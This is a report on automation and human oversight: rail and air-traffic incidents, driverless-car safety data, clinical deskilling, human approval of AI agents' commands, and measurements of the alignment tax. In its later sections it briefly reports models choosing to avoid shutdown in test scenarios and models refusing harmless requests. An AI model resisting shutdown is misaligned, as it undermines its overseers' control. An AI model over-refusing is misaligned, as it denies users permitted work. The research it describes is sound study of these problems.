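Overload is more visible in the control room. On 16 July 2024, faults in ageing equipment intermittently prevented Metrorail's controllers from seeing trains and signals on their screens. One controller was covering two jobs for five to ten minutes while a colleague took a break. A train operator near Brentwood rail yard reported having no speed commands. The operator and controller misunderstood each other about where the train was, and it passed a red signal. Nobody was hurt. The control centre learned of the overrun almost an hour later, when a WMSC employee who had been listening to the radio raised it.

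A similar combination led to the deaths of 71 people on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian passenger jet carrying many schoolchildren collided with a cargo plane near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Controllers in Zurich were managing the airspace. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published its findings in 2004.

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years on quiet nights. The other was working at two workstations, on different radio frequencies. Technicians were servicing the radar system, so the display that would have warned of a conflict between aircraft was off. The main telephone system was also off, and the backup line had a fault. When a delayed airliner needed to land at nearby Friedrichshafen, the controller spent time trying to phone the airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose warning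 system was working, saw two aircraft converging and could not get through to Zurich either.

The Zurich controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed its collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended. An audible conflict alarm in Zurich was still working and sounded 32 seconds before the crash, but nobody noticed it.

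Workload had risen because one controller was doing two people's work, and the tool that might have caught the resulting mistake was missing. Either a second controller or a working display might have prevented the accident, so we can't assign a share of the deaths to the missing automation. The BFU also blamed contradictory international rules about whether pilots should obey a controller or the on-board system. Controllers had worked alone on quiet nights for years without a collision, which presumably made the practice look safe.

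The maintenance was planned, unlike a ransomware attack, but nobody had properly explained to the controllers what it would switch off or called in extra staff to make up for it. Planning an outage helps only if the plan covers the people who will take on the work. Deference to human authority also contributed to the collision, since the aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the collision-avoidance system's instructions. International rules now require pilots to follow the on-board system when it conflicts with a controller.

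In December 2025, Metrorail permanently combined the two controllers' jobs at one of its control room desks into a single role, after the WMSC had checked the training and procedures and agreed to the change. This is safer than having one controller cover for an absent colleague, because the new job is designed for one person. But the WMSC also found in 2025 that Metrorail did not have enough controllers, so few are available to cover the new role.

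### RAND's model of waiting for safer cars

Metrorail and Zurich lost automation they already had. For driverless cars, the question has been how long to keep them off the road while people go on driving. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated the harm that waiting would cause.

Kalra and Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. For each year, their model multiplied the miles people drove by the expected deaths per mile, did the same for driverless cars, and added the results. They varied how quickly people would adopt the cars, how quickly the cars would improve and how much driving would help them improve, which produced hundreds of possible futures. Over the long term, the early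 policy saved more lives in every future they examined, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over the short term, it did so in nearly all of them.

Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, close to the US total at the time, and driverless cars drive a tenth of all miles instead. The driverless cars would save 400 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and 3,600 if they were 90% safer. The first cars would therefore save few lives directly, and the case for allowing them early depends on this making better cars common sooner. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly on test tracks and in simulations, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths than if progress depended on early use.

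The model is now mainly of historical interest. It was built around cars that ordinary people would buy, but the first large driverless services were company-run taxi fleets in a few cities. It also treated safety as an average that improves with experience, and public trust doesn't grow as steadily. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Allowing driverless cars early could save fewer lives than a more cautious policy if it leads to a crash and then a ban.

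### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo runs the largest US robotaxi service and has by far the most data. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers. The paper covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with US regulators. For human drivers, they used police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted for unreported injuries and for the streets where Waymo drives most.

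Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes that injured someone, 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The estimate for injuries of any kind is the most reliable because those crashes are relatively common. Waymo had only a handful of serious crashes, so the estimate for those is much less precise.

Waymo supplied and analyzed the data, and police and company reports record crashes differently. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re avoided part of this problem by counting liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected for human drivers. To account for older cars without modern safety features, the study also compared Waymo with drivers of recent models, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Neither study compares Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers,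 but a ban on driverless taxis would shift trips to human drivers in general, including some who are tired or drunk.

Deaths are harder to compare. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that driverless cars have not driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. In a separate RAND study from 2016, Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles by September 2025. A large drop in injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, though not certain, because a machine that avoids common crashes could still handle a few unusual, deadly situations badly.

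More miles would not fully solve the problem, because Waymo keeps changing the software its cars share, and a good record for one version may not carry over to the next. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in several places drove past stopped school buses. The cars had repeated the same mistake, but one correction could reach the whole fleet.

### Rules that require a human driver

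Despite this record, some governments insist on a driver. When New York City gave Waymo its first testing permit, in August 2025, state law required a person at the wheel, and the permit covered up to eight cars. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial driverless taxis in the state outside the city, but withdrew the plan the next month. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle.

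The crash comparisons don't directly test such rules, because they compare driverless cars with ordinary human driving. A car that drives itself while a person watches might be safer than either, or the person might take over at the wrong time, as some Metrorail operators did with the cancel button. Such rules also make each ride more expensive. If that keeps the service small, people will make most of the same journeys in cars they drive themselves and, going by Waymo's figures, more of them will be hurt.

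Rail officials are having the same argument. Almost every US mass transit system still requires an operator on board, according to the Associated Press' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026). Honolulu already has a fully automatic line, Los Angeles wants to build one, and officials in Washington have advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one of Metrorail's lines. Metrorail's automatic trains were still missing platforms several times a day in June 2026, which suggests caution about the timing.

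The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is the best argument for keeping a driver in the car. Much of the city lost electricity, and its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the employees fell behind, and cars stopped in junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. The confirmation step had worked well when few cars needed it. A driver in every car would have prevented the backlog, but would have had almost nothing to do on any other day.

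## Studies of people as checkers and as backup

Many restrictions on AI give staff the same two jobs as a safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to notice when the car is making a mistake and then take over. A sign-off rule works only if people can spot the AI's errors, and a rule that hands work back to people works only if they can still do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) questioned both assumptions when computers were taking over the control of industrial plants.

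### Why monitoring and takeover are hard

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that operators lose skills they don't use. Someone who once ran a plant smoothly by hand may overcorrect like a beginner after years of watching a computer do it. Operators who only monitor also lack a current sense of what the plant is doing. In manual plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out, but a person who takes over in an emergency has to act at once. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but is likely to have the opposite.

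Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it isn't clear by what standard a person should judge those decisions. Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task". In one experiment she described, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

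Her paper is mainly argument, but later experiments support part of it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps while it works but hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. They had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one thing rises or falls with another, but not by how much.

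| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The first result is solid, but the others are weaker. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found no effect and one found the opposite. The damage looked greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do (−0.90), but that figure comes from only two experiments. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most of the rest used students.

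*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) looked for the effect in licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with varying amounts of automation. Contrary to the prediction, more automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation. It had no detectable effect on workload or on performance when something failed. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to them.

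In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer help kept working. More help ought to make such a fault easier to handle, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the help itself disappears. It had only eight crews in each condition, and its awareness questions covered which readings mattered rather than what they currently showed. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less aware of what was happening. In a separate experiment by Tao, which also fits the older pattern, nuclear operators with more automated emergency procedures performed better and had a lower mental workload, but were less aware of the situation.

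A restriction takes the help away, and the simulator study did not test that case. Nobody has shown that professionals in a complex plant cope well with losing it, but the evidence that they cope badly comes mostly from students doing simpler tasks.

### Three studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a better place to look for deskilling, because experienced doctors do the procedure thousands of times and a single number describes how well they do it. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The number is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

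Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared unaided examinations by the same 19 doctors in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

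Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the drop happened because relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Loss of skill through disuse is not very convincing either, because the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the free places to people on waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but if the new patients only took places that screening patients used to fill, the doctors were no busier. The study has no data on the time spent on each examination, which would help to settle this. Even with the software on, doctors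 found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, slightly less than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, or the later patients could have had fewer adenomas to find.

Outside experts were also cautious. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that examination times were missing, that the patients differed, and that detection in this group was already low compared with the 35% US doctors aim for. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The consequences for patients are also unclear, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

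In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) tracked detection for three years at a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate, and the rest showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal.

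*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a restriction. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is slightly different from the measure used in the other two studies.

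| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations analysed | 1,443, all unaided | 4,712, half of them unaided | 5,013 in three phases |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No novices | 6 experienced, 7 less so |
| Comparison | Three months before and after AI arrived | Trend over three years | Before, during and after AI use |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

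The Polish and Japanese results can both be right. Doctors may improve with ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. If unaided detection fell as soon as the software arrived, a study that tracked only the later trend might miss the drop. But the Japanese centre divided its patients equally between the two kinds of room throughout, which protects its comparison against a sudden change like the one in Poland.

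Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline may be a temporary lapse of attention that ends when the AI is withdrawn. That would make restriction safer, but the Norwegian study is a weak test of it. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. The confidence interval also includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as Poland's. The less experienced doctors did benefit from the software, and their detection rate rose to 39.5% while they used it. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after it was withdrawn, and growing experience may have hidden a loss among the others.

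Bainbridge was more worried about the next generation, because the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work that their successors won't have done. Most of the doctors in these studies had learned the job before AI arrived. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own than those who learned without it, but they studied only six doctors.

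### Alerts, advice and approvals

Hospitals have for years used a simple form of checking in which software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact, and the doctor changes the order or overrides the warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 of these warnings in 2020, or 92%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates also exceed 90% elsewhere, and that false alarms can make overriding habitual.

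Doctors can override a warning without ignoring it. In Medina, the most common reasons they gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). Both are ways of responding to the warning, provided the doctors did what they said.

Doctors also respond differently to better-chosen alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about certain painkillers for patients who break them down slowly for genetic reasons. From 2020 to 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, and the rate didn't rise over time. They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before but only about 4% when the patient hadn't, which looks more like judgement than habit. The contrast with Medina is large, but the comparison is loose because the hospitals and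 drugs differ.

An AI that suggests an answer can mislead people in a way that a simple warning can't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the system was wrong, even though they had access to the information needed to catch the mistake.

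*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment that tested this. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention. When the estimates were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53–67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96–120% worse, where 100% worse means they could no longer tell the two apart.

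Many of the misleading estimates concerned cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Further analysis suggested that the AI had changed how participants assessed the patients, so the researchers don't think they were being lazy. Adding notes that pointed to the relevant vital signs made no significant difference. This is a problem for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who are aware of automation bias, because awareness may not be enough to correct the bias.

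The AI could still improve performance on average. If every case were either a best case or a worst case, it would do so as long as fewer than about 36% of its estimates were misleading. Most useful systems should have a lower rate than that. But the average counts all mistakes as equally harmful, and a nurse whom the AI has reassured about a dying patient may not check again in time.

Users of AI agents face many more decisions of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

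In a more worrying test by Anthropic, reported by the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that screens each command, stopped 89% of the same commands. Its rate stayed flat during long sessions, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

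Anthropic made automated review the default for most of its subscription plans in August 2026. It has a commercial interest in the change, because business customers who adopted the automated mode produced about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier is too large to dismiss. If people and the classifier missed commands independently of each other, adding human approval to the classifier would raise the share stopped from 89% to only about 90.5%. A stronger argument for keeping people involved is that a flaw in a shared classifier affects every user at once.

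In the pharmacy example, slow checks helped only if they caught more than 39% of the AI's errors. A catch rate of 13.6% would raise the total from 16 errors a day to about 19. Pharmacists reading prescriptions may well do better than testers approving commands, but a hospital should find out whether they do before making sign-off compulsory.

### Practice, fewer approvals and gradual withdrawal

An organisation that gives its AI little to do may overload its staff immediately, while one that relies on its AI heavily may discover years later that staff can't take the work back. If lack of practice had already raised the pharmacists' error rate by a quarter, cutting the AI from 600 tasks to 300 would leave the pharmacy with 25 errors a day instead of 21. Managers are more likely to guard against overload because it causes queues and overtime within days, whereas they don't notice lost skill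 until someone switches the AI off.

Scheduled manual practice is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't feasible. The World Economic Forum essay proposes similar practice for office workers who use AI, and would also require overseers to show that they can override the system. Metrorail's operators also stayed in practice during the years they drove manually, but Metrorail had to give up automatic driving altogether.

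Practice adds little risk when staff have spare time. If the pharmacists took back 60 of the AI's 600 tasks, their load would rise from 0.5 to 0.575, still within their slack, and total errors would fall slightly. If managers had already cut capacity from 800 tasks to 500, the same practice would raise the load from 0.8 to 0.92 and total errors from about 19 a day to 22. An organisation therefore needs to set aside time for practice before it cuts posts.

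Practice may not be enough, though. The Polish doctors worked without AI on nearly half of their patients, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was inattention, more unaided work would help little, and regular feedback on each doctor's detection rate might help more. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses.

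More evidence supports asking people for fewer, better-chosen approvals. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, and infers that they read the plans and approve the requests without reading them. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety, and a sound plan can still include a dangerous step. But asking people to approve only plans and a few high-risk actions, while software screens everything else, reduces their workload and focuses their attention where they already seem to give it. Actions that the software wrongly passes could go unreviewed, so someone should regularly check a random sample of those it passes.

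Two other ideas are less promising. Employers could plant fake errors to keep checkers alert, but Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends making automation more transparent, so that people understand what it is doing when it fails. That may help operators of complex machinery, but the added notes did little to protect the nurses from misleading estimates.

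Some failures happen too fast for a human to step in. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it. If stopping is safe and causes little disruption, the system can shut itself down. For example, an AI that handles prescription renewals can stop and leave a queue, as long as someone has time to work through it.

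Gradual withdrawal is sensible but largely untested, since none of these studies compared it with a sudden stop. A hospital could begin by switching its AI off on randomly chosen days, much as the Polish clinics did. That would give staff practice and show how well they work unaided, though small changes would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period. If unaided work has become worse, staff need more practice before the restriction begins, or the AI should keep the tasks they can no longer do safely.

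## Measurements on AI models: the alignment tax

Pharmacists can end up with more manual work even if their hospital places no limits on its AI. If the developer's safety training makes the model worse at its job or more likely to refuse harmless requests, people have to do what the model no longer does. These losses are part of the alignment tax, and researchers can measure some of them with little effort by testing the same model before and after the training.

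### Three kinds of tax

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano was concerned about a tension between having an AI that reliably tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent.

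The online forum LessWrong describes the two extremes of the alignment tax. If there is no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, which would send as much work back to people as a complete ban. For anything in between, Christiano thought that either developers could accept the tax or researchers could look for ways to lower it.

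Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, separated three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model.
- A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate the model's answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before an aligned model is ready.

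Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment took about nine months, and by the time of Leike's post OpenAI could do something similar in three. During such a delay, people keep doing the work that the AI would do, as human drivers do in RAND's model of waiting for safer cars. A performance tax can leave them with extra work for as long as the AI is in use.

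Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to cancel it. One way to improve a model's results is "best-of-n", in which the model produces n answers to a question and a scoring program keeps the best one. If an aligned model needs two answers per question to match one answer from its unaligned version, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

The post's other example is a model that needs four answers on 10% of its tasks and one on the rest. Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and got a tax of 40%. A commenter noted that this is too high, because those tasks would have needed one answer anyway. For 100 tasks, the unaligned model produces 100 answers. The aligned model produces 90 for the ordinary tasks and 40 for the ten difficult ones, or 130 in total, so the tax is 30%. In general, the tax is the share of tasks that need extra answers multiplied by n − 1, where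 n is the number of answers each of those tasks needs.

Computing is usually much cheaper than a professional's time, so a 30% tax of this kind might hardly matter to a hospital. But extra answers help only if a program can identify the right one. If a pharmacist has to choose, part of the tax is the pharmacist's time, and if the model refuses every time, more attempts don't help.

### Early results

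In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest interventions did not reduce the performance of large models. In 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, which it had trained on human feedback, meaning that people compared the model's answers and training made the preferred kind more likely. Its scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

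The tax on InstructGPT was negative by another measure, human preference. People who compared answers to real users' prompts preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. GPT-3 contained more knowledge, but it was hard to use because it had not been trained to be helpful.

Yong Lin and colleagues later studied the losses more systematically. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that human-feedback training made models lose some of their ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters from before and after the training, but it still left a slight loss.

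The alignment tax also seems to depend on model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which human-feedback training improved the test scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters but lowered those of smaller ones. That is encouraging for today's much larger models, though the paper also lists problems that get worse with size, such as flattering users. It proposes measuring, for each kind of risk, how much effort developers need to keep a model equally safe as it becomes more capable. If that effort grows faster than capability, a tax that is small today could become large.

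### A reasoning model that lost half its score

The most striking measurements concern reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B. Their developers built all three by training the same ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions.

The researchers then gave each model safety training with one of two sets of 1,000 examples. Both sets pair harmful questions with safe responses. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain a long chain of reasoning before the response. They trained each model on its set for five passes.

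Huang and colleagues measured ability with AIME24, a mathematics contest; GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions; and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They measured safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions and having a second model judge how many of the answers were harmful.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
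| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, about half of the model's score. Reasoning training had added less than that, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary Qwen model, which was also fairly safe. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Part of that loss is uncertain because the fall from 40% to 30% on AIME24 amounts to only three of its 30 problems.

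The other two models were tested only on GPQA in the published comparison, and the pattern was less consistent. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by just one point, but the model still answered 42% of the harmful questions, down from 51%. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by eight points and made it no safer. It gave harmful answers to 30.5% of the questions, compared with 29.5% before.

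Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their experiment supports this only for training on harmful questions alone, with no mathematics or harmless requests mixed in. OpenAI had mixed in other data to protect InstructGPT's abilities three years earlier. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so the development tax was very small, but the performance tax was very large. A developer willing to spend more on training might have preserved more of the model's ability.

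### How far the tax has fallen

Work from 2026 supports this, at least for small open models. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that the damage came from making a model imitate text unlike its own. They had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite the safety examples in its own words and then trained it on the rewritten versions.

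The model averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning before any safety training. Training on the original examples lowered the score to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on which of three sets the researchers used. With the rewritten examples, the score fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%, and the model was about as safe as with the originals. That still left a tax of 9 to 16 points. With two of the three sets, the model scored only slightly higher than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which scored 40.2%.

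Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to removing the loss. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives scores for them, and they mixed mathematics, coding and general questions with harmful ones. At each step, the method calculates one adjustment to the parameters that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it replaces s with:

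s′ = s − [(s·r)/(r·r)]·r

The method removes the part of the safety adjustment, s, that points against r, the direction that improves reasoning. For example, if reasoning improves towards the east and the safety adjustment points north-west, the method moves the model north. The correction is exact only for very small steps, so some damage to reasoning can still build up over a long training run.

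Sun and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, while safety scores rose sharply, from an average of 44% to 93% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, but their main comparison for that model includes no mathematics or coding.

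The 7-billion-parameter model's average over five tests fell by only 0.7 points, but it lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which could matter to someone who uses it for programming. Small gains on other tests made up for less than half of that loss. The correction may matter less than its prominence in the paper suggests. Without it, the model still scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, a far smaller drop than the collapse in Huang's experiment. A model that learns from its own answers isn't imitating anyone else's text, so this result fits Xie's explanation of where the damage comes from.

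Other approaches also cause little loss of capability. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports the effect of a new safety method on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points. On the other four tests, the average change for each model was between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while models with 6.9 billion parameters were first learning from general text. They added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well when a lot is at stake. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests, for example by avoiding shutdown. The share of answers choosing that action fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions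 that had no matching documents. Average ability across seven tests fell by at most four points. A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real power, but this experiment addresses the danger of an AI acting against its users, whereas most of the others address requests from bad users.

| Study | Parameters | Change in average ability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 32 billion | −30.9 |
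| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | 32 billion | −7.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, original examples | 7 billion | −39.3 to −17.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, rewritten examples | 7 billion | −15.5 to −9.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | −0.7 to +1.5 |
| *Addition by Subtraction*, without TruthfulQA | 2 to 8 billion | −1.4 to +0.3 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | −4 at worst |

The rows use different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, Xie's model lost 17 points with a set of safety examples called STAR-1, while a DeepSeek model of the same size lost only four in Sun's comparison, which used other tests. The researchers also chose which benchmarks to report for their own methods.

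There is much less public evidence about the tax on the strongest commercial models, because outsiders can rarely test a version without safety training. For open models, researchers can approximate such a version. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) takes finished models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and disables the internal feature that triggers refusals, leaving most other abilities intact. This gives an estimate of the tax from refusal training, but it can't undo everything else that alignment changed.

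The evidence on whether more capable models are also safer is mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched reasoning on and off in four small Qwen3 models without changing anything else. Unsafe answers became more common with reasoning on, rising from 31.7% to 40.8% in one model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. Reasoning probably improves safety in a model that has learned to think about safety, and otherwise helps the model work out how to comply with harmful requests. Using only 30 training prompts, Latif and colleagues also greatly improved the safety of another reasoning model, which has 3 billion parameters and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics.

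### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of mathematics and science don't detect over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The safety score in the table is the average of two tests with harmful requests.

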